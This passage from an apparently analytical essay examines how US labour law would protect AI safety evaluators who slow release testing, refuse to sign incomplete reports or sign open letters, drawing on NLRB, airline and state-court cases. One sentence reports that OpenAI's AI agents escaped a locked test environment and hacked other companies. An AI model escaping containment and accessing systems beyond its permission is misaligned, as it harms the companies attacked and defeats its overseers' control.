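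The administrative law judge who first heard the case considered the whole campaign protected. Because the overtime was voluntary, employees who declined it were not imposing their own terms on the company. The judge found no objective evidence that following the safety rules had slowed work or reduced productivity. Managers also had not told employees that they were following the rules too strictly.

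The Board assumed the judge was right that the inside game was protected, but still upheld the lockout. It reasoned that the unions had used the inside game to win a contract and that the company could respond with an economic weapon of its own. But it found that the company broke the law by cutting off health insurance and some injury benefits that employees had already earned. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *Local 702, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers v. National Labor Relations Board* (2000), holding that an employer may respond to protected activity.

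That ruling does not mean an employer may fire people for a protected work-to-rule. The D.C. Circuit distinguished the lockout, which applied to everyone the unions represented, from earlier cases in which companies had singled out particular employees for their actions. One of those companies had shut out only the workers who refused to supply their own tools, although their contract said they didn't have to. A lockout also leaves employees with jobs to return to. Using one would be awkward for an AI developer facing Case B, because locking out the evaluators would stop the tests unless others could run them.

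In two earlier cases involving the machinery maker Caterpillar, the Board had assumed the opposite, that work-to-rule tactics were not protected, and still found that the company had broken the law. These decisions do not establish whether an employer may fire people for following its rules to the letter. The administrative law judge's reasoning in *Central Illinois* is the most favourable to employees, but it relied heavily on the lack of proof of a slowdown. An AI developer with dated records of every test run might easily provide that proof.

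### The case for protecting slowdowns

Several legal scholars think the Board has never given a good reason for denying protection to partial and repeated strikes. Craig Becker, a labour lawyer who later joined the Board, argued in *Better Than a Strike* (1994) that the rules had kept employees from adapting the strike to changing workplaces. Michael LeRoy, in *Creating Order Out of CHAOS and Other Partial and Intermittent Strikes* (2000), considered it inconsistent that the law protects joint action by workers but lets employers fire them for partial and repeated strikes.

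The NLRB's General Counsel, who prosecutes cases before the Board, cited both scholars in a *Brief Insert* (2016) that argued for changing the law on repeated strikes. The Board had sometimes objected that such strikes were meant to throw a company into confusion. The General Counsel replied that all strikes are meant to disrupt, and that employees should not lose protection because their strike is effective. An employer can also defend itself by locking out strikers until they promise to work on its terms. The Yale Law Journal's 1951 note had made a similar point about slowdowns, adding that employees who cannot use a mild form of pressure may turn to a full strike, and that poorer workers may be unable to afford one.

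The *Walmart* majority sided with the employer, reasoning that in a genuine strike employees withhold all their labour until they win or give up, and the employer can look for permanent replacements. It said that employees who leave for a few days, intending to leave again, return before the employer can realistically replace them. The employer also finds it hard to settle their demands in time to prevent the next surprise walkout. OnLabor's *Making Bad Law Worse* (2019) objected to applying this reasoning to four walkouts spread over 13 months. The dissenting Board member, Lauren McFerran, likewise stressed the months between the walkouts and the strikers' lack of a union.

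The employer's argument is stronger against slowdowns than it was against the Walmart strikers, who lost pay for the days they missed. Someone who works at half speed on full pay gives up very little, and the employer may struggle to identify who is doing it. The General Counsel's proposal reflected this difference. It would have protected repeated strikes only if employees stopped work completely, and not if the stoppages were so short and frequent that they amounted to a slowdown. The Yale note's criticism of *Elk Lumber* is more persuasive, because that company never told the loaders what it expected. Evaluators whose manager has never set a deadline shorter than the one in the safety framework could make the same complaint.

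### Airline and railway injunctions

Courts have dealt more directly with safety as a reason for slowing down in cases involving airlines. Under the Railway Labor Act, an airline and a union that cannot agree on a contract must go through mediation by the federal National Mediation Board. The union may strike only after the board, which controls the pace of mediation, has released the two sides and another 30 days have passed. Until then, the union must not use economic pressure, and a court can enjoin a slowdown as well as a strike. Courts have applied this restriction to work-to-rule campaigns since at least 1966, in a case involving the Long Island Rail Road.

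The union must also try to stop its members from slowing work. In *Delta Air Lines v. Air Line Pilots Association* (2001), pilots had collectively refused overtime during contract talks. A district court declined to issue an injunction, but the Eleventh Circuit held that it should have done so, whether or not the union had started the campaign, because the union had not done everything possible to end it.

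American Airlines accused its mechanics of refusing overtime and delaying repairs during contract talks, and in August 2019 a federal judge in Texas issued a permanent injunction against their unions. Mechanics who report safety violations have separate whistleblower rights, but those rights did not entitle the unions to slow the airline down.

### The US Airways safety campaign

In 2011 the pilots' union at US Airways said it was trying to repair a bad safety culture, while the airline said the union was using safety to win a contract. US Airways had merged with America West in 2005, but almost six years later the pilots still had no joint contract. Pilots from the old US Airways, known as the East pilots, were also in a bitter dispute over seniority with the West pilots, who came from America West. Federal mediators had not released the union to strike.

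The safety campaign had some basis. The union commissioned a survey from an aviation safety specialist, who concluded that the airline's safety culture was "generally negative and in need of intervention". US Airways declined to take part, saying that pilots had given unprofessional and sometimes profane answers to its own recent audit. Between March and May 2011, the union then released six videos in which it urged pilots not to fly when fatigued, to resist pressure to leave on time, and to refuse aircraft with minor faults if accepting them would compromise safety. Pilots already had authority to do all this. Airline rules allowed the company to postpone repairs to some minor faults, but a pilot could still decline the aircraft.

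From May the East pilots' performance changed sharply. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *US Airways, Inc. v. US Airline Pilots Association* (2011), the judge accepted these figures from the airline's statistical expert:

| East pilots | Earlier average | From May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a reported maintenance fault | 23.56% | 33.48% in the week ending 26 July |
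| Fatigue calls per month | 6.6 | 17 in May, 19 in June, 21 in the first 25 days of July |
| Flights arriving on time | 79% | Almost 11 percentage points lower, after allowing for weather and other factors |

The expert estimated that there was roughly a one in 800,000 chance that the rise in fault reports was random. Pilots also spent about a minute and a half longer taxiing per flight in total. The airline attributed more than 8,000 additional delays and nine or ten cancellations a day to the slowdown, and estimated its losses at about $377,000 a day.

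These figures show a change, but a sincere safety campaign could also make pilots report more faults. Two other comparisons helped the airline's case more. The West pilots, who flew for the same company, kept to their usual patterns. The East pilots' fault reports had risen much more at airports where US Airways had no maintenance staff of its own, so that a report was more likely to delay or cancel the flight. If pilots were only being more careful, it is hard to see why the airport should have mattered so much.

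The judge did not accept all the airline's evidence. US Airways said that the pilots who test other pilots had cut their voluntary flights from 7.5 a month to 2.3. The judge called these figures unreliable, partly because the airline had not shown that it was still requesting as many flights. The union offered no statistical expert, and its cross-examination of the airline's expert did not undermine the results.

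The judge inferred why the pilots had slowed down mainly from what the union had told them. In one message, its strike preparation committee urged pilots to meet or exceed safety standards and said they would no longer tolerate unfair working conditions. The judge could think of no reason for that committee to discuss safety in this way unless it was connected with the contract. Another publication explained, under a safety heading, that the government counted a flight as on time if it arrived less than 15 minutes late. Anonymous messages told pilots to arrive at least 15 minutes late, and stickers on aircraft read "+16". A box mailed from the union's headquarters contained luggage tags with "Safety First" on one side and "I am ready to strike" on the other.

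The judge also considered how pilots pressed one another to join in. The union gave yellow "Safety First" lanyards to pilots who showed they were "on board". It invited nominations for a mock award for pilots who helped the company, and anonymous messages ridiculed some of those pilots by name. The union denied responsibility for the messages, but the judge held that it had at least approved them, because it knew about them and did nothing meaningful to stop them. The slogans were more suspect because earlier cases had treated phrases such as "work safe" as familiar signals for a slowdown.

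On 28 September 2011 the judge issued a preliminary injunction against slowdowns, work-to-rule campaigns and any concerted refusal to perform normal duties. The union had to tell pilots to stop acting together to taxi slowly, write up all maintenance items, call in fatigued or refuse aircraft that met the requirements for flight. The airline did not have to prove that every safety concern was false, because it was enough that the union had encouraged this conduct partly to get a better contract.

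The union argued that an injunction would hamper real safety work. The judge wrote that the order did not interfere with a pilot's duty to keep passengers safe and should not discourage good-faith efforts to do so. The union's witnesses included a pilot whom the airline had taken off flying duty for 20 days after she refused an aircraft that was legal to fly but that she thought unsafe. The judge gave this little weight against the evidence of a coordinated campaign. The judge's answer is sound in principle, but it leaves individual pilots in an uncomfortable position, because a defect reported during contract talks can be real and the order does not set out how a pilot can show that a report is sincere.

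AI developers could not obtain an injunction on this basis, because the Railway Labor Act doesn't apply to them. But the same kind of evidence that persuaded the judge could help a developer show that evaluators had agreed to slow their work.

### Cases B and C under the NLRA

The evaluators in Case B closely fit the *Elk Lumber* definition. They can finish the tests in four days, they have agreed to take ten, and the company objects. They can reply that the company itself set the ten-day limit, which is a better argument than the timber loaders' reliance on quotas at other plants. But the limit allows the evaluators to take ten days and does not require it.

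The repeat runs are easier to defend than the rest of the delay. If the framework requires them, evaluators who stop skipping them are doing more of their job, and the administrative law judge's reasoning in *Central Illinois* gives them some support. If the repeat runs add three days and the evaluators spend another three waiting, the waiting is a slowdown by almost any definition.

A manager could remove much of the uncertainty by setting a seven-day deadline, which leaves enough time for every required run. Evaluators who then took ten days would be refusing a clear and reasonable instruction. If the manager instead demanded the results in four days and told the evaluators to omit the repeat runs, the evaluators might have a claim under a law that protects refusals to break safety rules, but *Elk Lumber* would still make a Section 7 claim difficult.

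The company would look for evidence like that in the US Airways case. Messages about the release date would hurt the evaluators' case, and so would evidence that a second team still finished the same tests in four days. Their case would be stronger if they had complained about unreliable results months earlier and now did the repeat runs on every model, including those with no release date. This could persuade the Board that they had changed their methods to get more reliable results, but it would be less convincing if they had also agreed in writing to cause delay.

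They would have a stronger claim if they all stopped work and demanded enough time to test properly, just as the Baltimore machinists walked out over the cold. The company could replace them but could not lawfully fire them for the walkout. Finding replacements who could run the tests might take longer than the six days the company had hoped to save.

In Case C, where all five agree to stop weekend work, protection depends largely on whether that work is compulsory. Salaried researchers often have no fixed hours, and they may have come in at weekends out of habit or because colleagues did. If the work is voluntary, *Central Illinois* gives some support for treating their refusal as protected, although the Board only assumed this. In a 1982 case about lift builders, a federal appeals court held that a joint refusal of voluntary overtime could still be a strike. The ruling matters most to employees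 who have promised not to strike, and these evaluators have no union contract with such a promise.

If the company can require weekend work, the evaluators are in a weaker position. *Polytech* would give them a presumption of protection for refusing together to work one weekend. Agreeing to refuse every weekend while working normally from Monday to Friday puts them much closer to the Honolulu transit workers, and the company could probably fire them. They would still have an advantage over the evaluators in Case B, because working hours are an ordinary employment issue and they would not have to persuade the Board that Section 7 covers concerns about the safety of an AI model.

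## Whether labour law covers AI researchers and their safety concerns

Section 7 of the NLRA protects an evaluator only if the NLRA covers the evaluator's job, the dispute concerns employees' interests as employees, and the evaluator acted with colleagues or on their behalf. The NLRA covers most evaluators' jobs, so their safety complaints are more likely to go unprotected because they concern the public or because one person makes them alone.

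### Supervisors and managerial employees

The NLRA expressly covers professional employees, so a doctorate or a high salary doesn't exclude a researcher. The Act does exclude independent contractors and supervisors, and the Supreme Court has held that it also excludes managerial employees.

A supervisor is someone who can use independent judgement to exercise at least one of twelve powers over other employees, such as hiring, firing, disciplining, promoting or assigning work. Someone who can only recommend these actions also qualifies if the employer normally follows the recommendations without making its own inquiries. The employer has to prove that someone is a supervisor. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), a case about hospital nurses, the Board held that directing colleagues counts only if the employer holds the person accountable for how those colleagues perform.

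The managerial exclusion comes from *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974). The company's 25 buyers chose suppliers, negotiated prices and could place smaller orders without approval. When they sought a union, the Board argued that the NLRA excluded managers only if union membership would conflict with their work on labour relations. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that it excludes all employees who "formulate and effectuate management policies". The Court sent the case back to the Board, which decided that the buyers were not managerial.

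In 1980 the Court applied the exclusion to professors at Yeshiva University, who in practice decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. But it added that professionals do not become managers just by using their judgement on projects assigned to them. That helps an evaluator who applies tests and danger thresholds that somebody else approved, even if the evaluator has to decide how many repeat runs a result needs. An evaluator who writes the thresholds is closer to the professors, and so more likely to be excluded.

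Whether a research lead is a supervisor or an ordinary employee depends on the lead's actual powers. A lead who writes performance reviews that settle bonuses and who moves people between projects would be a supervisor. A lead who chooses the team's experiments while a manager elsewhere handles reviews and pay would probably be an ordinary employee. Some leads now spend much of their time directing AI agents, but this should not count as supervision because the statute refers to power over "other employees".

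Members of a release board are the least likely to be protected. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, consists of company leaders, many of whom presumably supervise staff. Even a member with no staff could count as a managerial employee if the company usually follows the group's recommendations, though a member whose advice the leadership regularly ignored would have a better claim to protection.

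The people with the most formal power to delay a release are therefore the easiest to fire for using it. An employer may lawfully dismiss a supervisor for joining the evaluators' protest, but not for refusing to break labour law. A research lead who won't punish evaluators for a protected walkout therefore has some protection.

### SpaceX and the staff of xAI

The NLRA does not apply to employers governed by the Railway Labor Act. In January 2026, a federal agency classified SpaceX as one of these employers, and less than three weeks later SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI.

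The dispute began in summer 2022, when SpaceX employees circulated an open letter that sharply criticised Elon Musk's public statements, as Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit* recounts. Eight dismissed engineers filed charges with the NLRB that November. The NLRB issued a complaint against SpaceX in January 2024, and SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the proceedings were unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit put the NLRB hearing on hold.

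SpaceX also argued that it was a carrier by air and so came under the Railway Labor Act. The NLRB refused to dismiss the case on that ground in March 2024. A year later, under a new administration, its acting General Counsel joined SpaceX in asking the court to let the NLRB refer the question to the National Mediation Board.

The National Mediation Board sided with SpaceX in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026). The engineers had argued that only Congress could extend the law to spaceflight. The board replied that it had applied the law to helicopter companies since 1957, and that rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners. It considered SpaceX a "common carrier" because the company offers launches to anyone willing to pay, even if few people can afford one. It also held that a separate provision on carriers of government mail covers SpaceX, because the company carries letters and packages to astronauts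 under contracts with NASA.

The NLRB then dropped the engineers' case for lack of jurisdiction and signalled that it would stay out of future ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026). *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the Fifth Circuit dismissed SpaceX's remaining appeal in June. More than three years after the engineers filed their charges, the NLRB had not ruled on whether SpaceX had fired them lawfully.

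Employees without a union lose a great deal of protection when they move from the National Labor Relations Act to the Railway Labor Act. The Railway Labor Act protects their right to form and choose a union, but it has no equivalent of Section 7's broad protection for "other concerted activities", and no agency would prosecute SpaceX under it for firing engineers over an open letter.

It is unclear whether this now applies to xAI's staff. The National Mediation Board did not consider xAI, because SpaceX did not acquire it until 2 February 2026, according to the *S-1/A*, the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale. The Board's conclusion covers SpaceX and "its employees involved in space transportation operations". In a footnote, the Board discussed a 1963 decision in which a federal appeals court held that the Railway Labor Act did not cover Pan American employees who maintained a nuclear research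 station, because their work had nothing to do with the airline's transport business. Nobody had made that argument about the SpaceX engineers, but an evaluator who tests xAI's language models could make it and would have a good case.

SpaceX could reply that the statute covers anyone who does "any work" as an employee of an air carrier. It could also point to its plans for AI data centres in orbit, which would tie the AI business to its rockets. But SpaceX acknowledges in the prospectus that nobody has yet operated such a data centre, and the National Mediation Board says it generally bases its decisions on present operations rather than future plans.

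The corporate structure may also matter. The prospectus describes xAI as a party to its own contracts. If it remains a separate subsidiary, the National Mediation Board would normally ask whether its employees do work that airline staff traditionally do, and whether a carrier controls them. Testing a language model is not airline work. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that the business took that name in July, and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk said in October it would become SpaceXSI. These name changes do not show which company employs the staff.

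The NLRA probably still covers most xAI researchers, but a fired researcher could wait years for a ruling on that. If the Railway Labor Act applies instead and the staff form a union, xAI could be the only large AI developer able to seek the kind of injunction that US Airways won against its pilots.

### Complaints about work and complaints about the product

Section 7 protects action for "mutual aid or protection", which the Supreme Court read broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Employees at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter at the plant. The newsletter urged them to oppose adding the state's right-to-work law to the state constitution, and criticised the president's veto of a minimum wage increase. The company objected that it had no control over either issue. The Court held that employees may seek to "improve their lot as employees" through legislatures and other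 outside channels, but warned that some causes have too little connection with employees' interests to be protected.

AI safety staff can therefore appeal to Congress or the press without automatically losing protection, but what they ask for must relate to their jobs. The Board applied this requirement strictly in two decisions about other people's safety.

In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), two nursing home employees called a state hotline during hot weather to report excessive heat in the building. The Board held that the call was unprotected because they were concerned only for the residents, not about their own working conditions, even though they worked in the same heat.

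In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers in Massachusetts learned that their school district planned to give its bus contract to another company. They wrote to the school committee to object, and the new contractor later refused to hire the letter writers. The Board considered each letter separately. It protected drivers who had written about their pay and benefits, even if they had also mentioned children's safety, but not those who had written only about the children or had mainly disparaged the company.

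An AI safety complaint can often be read as being about either the employees' own working conditions or danger to the public. Suppose evaluators tell their manager that four days is too short for the release tests. They may mean that they are exhausted from working weekends, that the company will blame them if a test they skipped would have revealed a danger, or that putting their names to poor work will damage their professional reputations. These are all concerns they have as employees. They may instead mean that the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Under the reasoning in *Orchard Park*, a complaint limited to that danger is unprotected, even though the danger is more serious than the employees' other concerns.

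Healthcare cases show how employees can connect safety concerns to their own working conditions. In *Valley Hospital Medical Center* (2007), the National Labor Relations Board protected a nurse who had said publicly that low staffing was putting patients at risk, because staffing levels affect nurses' workload as well as patients' care. An AI evaluator can similarly argue that the time allowed for testing affects both their workload and the reliability of the results. The workload has to be a real concern, but it need not be the main one.

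*Eastex* requires a link between the complaint and the evaluators' position as employees. The broader argument that a catastrophic AI model would endanger them does not supply that link, because they would share the danger with the whole population. The argument for protection is stronger if the complaint is about automation, because a researcher who opposes using AI to do AI research may also be trying to keep a job.

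In 2023 the Board broadened protection for employees who help others, ruling for an employee of the American Federation for Children who had sought support for a former colleague hoping to return. *What Employers Should Expect from the NLRB in 2026* (2026), by the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the decision as extending protection to advocacy for people who are not employees. But the Board reasoned that workers who help others can expect help in return, and that reasoning is hard to apply to the general public.

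The distinction creates poor incentives. A company that wants to hear about dangerous products would presumably rather receive a call like the nursing-home employees' than a complaint about pay. But Congress wrote the NLRA to deal with conflict between employers and employees, and left other laws to cover most reports of public danger.

### Disloyalty

Employees in a workplace dispute can lose protection if they publicly attack their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of ten technicians at the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company in Charlotte, North Carolina. During a dispute over a new contract, technicians there had distributed about 5,000 handbills accusing the company's television station of offering poor programmes and treating Charlotte as a second-class city. The handbills did not mention the dispute, and the Court treated them as disloyalty rather than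 as part of it.

The Board now asks whether a public criticism makes clear its connection to a labour dispute, and whether it is so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue that it loses protection. Harsh criticism can pass this test. An evaluator who posts that a new model is unsafe, without mentioning work, has much the same problem as the Charlotte technicians, because the post doesn't connect the criticism to a labour dispute. An evaluator who writes that management cut testing from ten days to four, and that the team objects to signing the results, has at least described a dispute.

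Even a safety complaint clearly connected to working conditions may not be protected. Workers at Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minneapolis campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. The National Labor Relations Board protected them, but in *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017) the Eighth Circuit disagreed, holding that the posters were a disloyal attack on the safety of the food. An AI developer would probably cite that decision against evaluators who publicise a model's dangers to win more time for tests. The decision does not bind federal courts in California, which are in a different circuit.

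### Abnormally dangerous work

Section 502, the NLRA's one provision specifically on danger, provides that employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work" at their place of employment are not on strike. This matters most to employees whose union contract forbids strikes, since it lets them stop work without breaching the contract. It also prevents the employer from permanently replacing them as it could ordinary strikers.

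In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court held that employees need objective evidence of the danger, not just an honest fear. The danger must also be where they work. An evaluator's belief that a model could help terrorists does not make the evaluator's office abnormally dangerous. Someone who tests a model's biological advice in a laboratory with broken ventilation might be protected, but only if they stop work, because Section 502 does not cover working slowly.

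### What makes action concerted

In 1984, two truck drivers who had refused to drive because of bad brakes got opposite rulings. Kenneth Prill, a non-union driver for Meyers Industries in Michigan, had complained about his truck's brakes. After an accident, he refused to drive the truck home and asked state officials to inspect it, and the company fired him. In *Meyers Industries*, the National Labor Relations Board held that an employee's action is concerted only if taken with other employees or on their authority, "and not solely by and on behalf of the employee himself". Prill had acted alone, although another driver had complained about the same truck.

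James Brown drove a rubbish lorry in Detroit for City Disposal Systems, which fired him after he refused to drive a vehicle with brakes he thought were faulty. His union contract said the company would not require employees to drive unsafe vehicles. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems*, the Supreme Court held that an employee who honestly and reasonably invokes a right in a collective agreement is continuing the joint effort that produced it. Brown could therefore engage in concerted activity while acting alone and without mentioning the contract.

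The evaluators in San Francisco are in Prill's position because they have no union contract. A developer's safety framework may contain a promise similar to the one in Brown's contract, but the employer wrote it alone, so an evaluator who invokes it is not enforcing a right that employees won together. If a union negotiated a clause that nobody must certify an incomplete test, *City Disposal* could protect an evaluator who invoked it, even when acting alone.

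In a second *Meyers* decision in 1986, the Board clarified that one person's action can be concerted if that person is trying to start group action or is bringing a group complaint to management. It can be hard to tell a group complaint from a personal one. The Board took a narrow view in *Alstate Maintenance* in 2019, when it held that an airport porter's remark was not concerted, though the porter had complained in front of colleagues that "we" had received no tip for a similar job before.

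The Board abandoned that approach in *Miller Plastic Products*, a case about an employee who questioned at a March 2020 staff meeting whether the plant should stay open during the pandemic. It now looks at all the circumstances, according to the NLRB's August 2023 announcement, *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity*. An evaluator who asks in a team meeting whether "we" will get enough time to repeat test runs has a reasonable claim under this test. The claim is stronger if colleagues have already discussed the problem, and weaker if the evaluator raises it privately and mentions only their own tests.

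### The NLRB in 2025 and 2026

A dismissed evaluator cannot personally take a Section 7 claim to court, so it matters a good deal who runs the NLRB. The evaluator must file a charge with the NLRB within six months, and its General Counsel then decides whether to prosecute. Courts will not normally review a refusal to prosecute.

The Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because it had too few members. Two Republican appointees, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, restored its quorum on 7 January 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules Against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026). In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, and gave the only Democrat, David Prouty, another term. One of the five seats remains vacant (Parsons Behle's *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents* (2026)). Macy gives Republicans the three votes that the Board by custom requires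 to overturn precedents, as Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026) explains. The president also has more control over the members because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended protection against removal for members of independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026).

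The General Counsel, Crystal Carey, wants to narrow the law on concerted activity. *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026), her memorandum of 26 August, lists *Miller Plastic* among the precedents she intends to ask the Board to revisit. She had not yet found a suitable case, and told regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. No known decision has overruled *Miller Plastic* since then. If the Board returns to a standard like the one in *Alstate*, evaluators will be safer saying explicitly that they speak for colleagues, or asking colleagues to join them, than relying on the word "we".

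Carey has also asked the Board to overturn its 2023 standard for workplace rules. Under that standard, as Labor Relations Update's *On the Chopping Block* (2026) describes it, a rule is unlawful if a reasonable employee could read it as discouraging protected activity. Overturning it would give AI developers more freedom to write broad confidentiality rules. Carey's memorandum also opposes a 2022 decision that let the Board order compensation for all foreseeable financial losses from an unlawful dismissal. Those losses could be large for a researcher with unvested shares.

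Several rulings have favoured employers. In May 2026 the Board upheld GE Appliances' dismissal of an employee who resisted mandatory overtime. She had cited an unresolved payroll problem and a toxic workplace, but the Board found that her resistance was not protected concerted activity (Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026)). The Board has also upheld Tesla's restrictions on the use of its technology at a New York plant where employees were organising, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. Evaluators who plan a protest on their employer's messaging system may therefore be breaking a lawful rule, and their employer can probably read what they write.

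On 23 September the National Labor Relations Board's new majority made it easier to punish employees for misconduct during protected activity. The majority decided the case mostly on procedural grounds (Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct*, 2026). Under the restored test, the General Counsel must show that the employer knew of the protected activity and was hostile to it (Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity*, 2026). The employer can still win by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment for the misconduct alone. An evaluator who swears at a manager over a skipped test is now at greater risk of punishment than one who makes the same point politely.

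### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", the largest joint statement by AI employees so far, would have trouble qualifying for protection under Section 7, even though it was plainly concerted. The July 2026 letter asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development, and had 1,134 signatories on its first day. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that they worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller developers. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

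Suppose one of these companies fired five researchers for signing the letter. Some signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, are managers whom the NLRA excludes, but their signatures do not take protection away from ordinary employees. Under *Eastex*, the researchers would not lose protection for appealing to the government either. The weakest point in their claim would be the letter's subject, which is society's ability to control the pace of AI. The signatories did not present it as a complaint about their hours, pay or duties.

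The best argument for the five would be that the letter concerns automated AI development, which could replace AI researchers. Opposing the automation of one's own job is a classic labour cause. But the Board would look at what the signatories said and why, and would give little weight to a lawyer's later explanation if none of them had raised the loss of jobs.

The letter does not disparage any company's product, so it at least avoids disloyalty. OpenAI would find it especially awkward to call the signatories disloyal because, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company responded that it hoped to contribute to the work the letter called for. That response makes a dismissal less likely but does not make it unlawful.

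### Google's dismissals in 2024

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more than 20 others over the following week, saying that they had disrupted work and obstructed colleagues. The organisers said that Google had also fired people who had not taken part.

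The dismissed employees filed a charge with the NLRB, arguing that their protest was directly connected to their working conditions. They had clearly acted together, and most were probably neither supervisors nor managers. They could argue that employees have an interest in what their employer makes them build. To agree, the Board would have to read "mutual aid or protection" broadly, because the protesters' central demand concerned a customer and the harm they believed it was doing abroad.

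Occupying an executive's office was also a problem, because the Board's test for protests on the premises weighs how long employees stay and how much they interfere with others' work. A petition for the right to refuse military projects would have avoided that problem and been closer to a demand about employees' duties.

### Cases A to D under the three conditions

Only Case C, in which all five evaluators agree to stop weekend work, clearly meets all three conditions. They are ordinary professionals, they act together, and working hours are a standard employment issue. Their agreement matters because one evaluator who refused weekends for personal reasons would probably have no claim, as the case of the GE Appliances employee shows. The rule against partial strikes could still defeat the five evaluators' claim.

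Coverage is doubtful in Case B. The five act together, but they use the full ten days to delay the release, and that aim concerns the product. They have a reasonable argument that the delay also concerns their working conditions if they want it because four days leaves them overworked and answerable for unreliable results, but probably not if they simply think the model should not come out yet. Even if they succeed on this point, they would still face the slowdown doctrine.

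In Case A, the evaluator who refuses to sign an incomplete report has a real employment concern, because the company is demanding a personal signature on something misleading. But the evaluator acts alone and without a union contract, as Kenneth Prill did. The result could change if the five had already agreed not to sign incomplete reports and this evaluator was the first the manager asked.

The weakest claim belongs to the evaluator in Case D, who acts alone, apparently out of concern for the public, in sending a draft report to an outside safety group. The company can then cite the breach of confidentiality as its reason for the dismissal.

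## Exceptions to at-will employment made by the courts

Evaluators who act alone and out of concern for the public have weak claims under the NLRA, but some have better ones in state courts. Under the public-policy exception, at-will employees may sue if their employer fired them for a reason that violates a fundamental public policy, and they do not need a union or the support of colleagues to do so. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, counted 44 states with some version of this exception. They also warned that courts have asked employees to identify a specific breach of a statute, which was hard for AI staff when no federal law dealt with developing harmful AI.

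### Refusing to commit a crime

The exception began with a 1959 ruling by a California appeals court. The Teamsters union had told one of its business agents, Petermann, to lie under oath to a committee of the state legislature, and fired him after he told the truth. No statute forbade the dismissal, but the court ruled that he could sue, because letting employers fire people for refusing to commit perjury would encourage crime.

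Gordon Tameny managed the oil company Arco's relations with independent petrol stations around Bakersfield. He said Arco pressed him to bully the stations into cutting their prices to a level it had chosen, which would have been illegal price-fixing. He refused, and Arco fired him after 15 years, recording the reasons as "incompetence" and "unsatisfactory performance". Arco accepted that an employee in his position could sue for breach of contract. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980), the California Supreme Court also let him sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, so he could seek punitive damages as well as compensation. The court reasoned that the duty not to fire someone for refusing to commit a crime comes from the law, whatever the employment contract says.

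### Public, fundamental and found in law

The same court soon considered how far the exception extended beyond crimes. Daniel Foley, a branch manager at a company owned by Chase Manhattan Bank, learned that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer. He told a vice-president, who advised him to forget it. About two months later, the company fired him.

In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), Foley lost his public-policy claim because his warning served only his employer's private interest. The court asked whether he and the company could lawfully have agreed that he need not report such information. They could have, so no public policy was at stake. An agreement to fix prices at the employer's request, by contrast, would have been void.

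Foley's test is useful for thinking about safety checks. A developer and an evaluator can lawfully agree to skip the repeat runs if the developer's framework is purely voluntary, but not if a statute requires those runs to protect the public.

Vincent Gantt, a sales manager at an insurance company, supported a colleague's complaint of sexual harassment. The company pressed him to change his account before he spoke to state investigators, and later demoted him. A jury awarded him $1.34 million. The California Supreme Court upheld the award in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992) because obstructing such an investigation was a crime. It also held that the public policy behind such a claim must be "tethered" to a constitution or statute. The court noted that successful claims usually involve an employee who refused to violate a statute, performed a legal duty, exercised a legal right or reported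 a breach of an important law.

The majority worried that judges would otherwise mistake their own preferences for public policy. It also thought it fair to expect employers to know the statutes. Justice Joyce Kennard disagreed, pointing out that employers and their lawyers can read court decisions and professional codes just as easily.

Two years later, in *Turner v. Anheuser Busch, Inc* (1994), the court rejected a brewery manager's complaints about breaches of internal practices and union agreements. It held that the tort is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies". An evaluator who can cite only the company's safety framework would lose under that rule.

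### An inspector of aircraft parts

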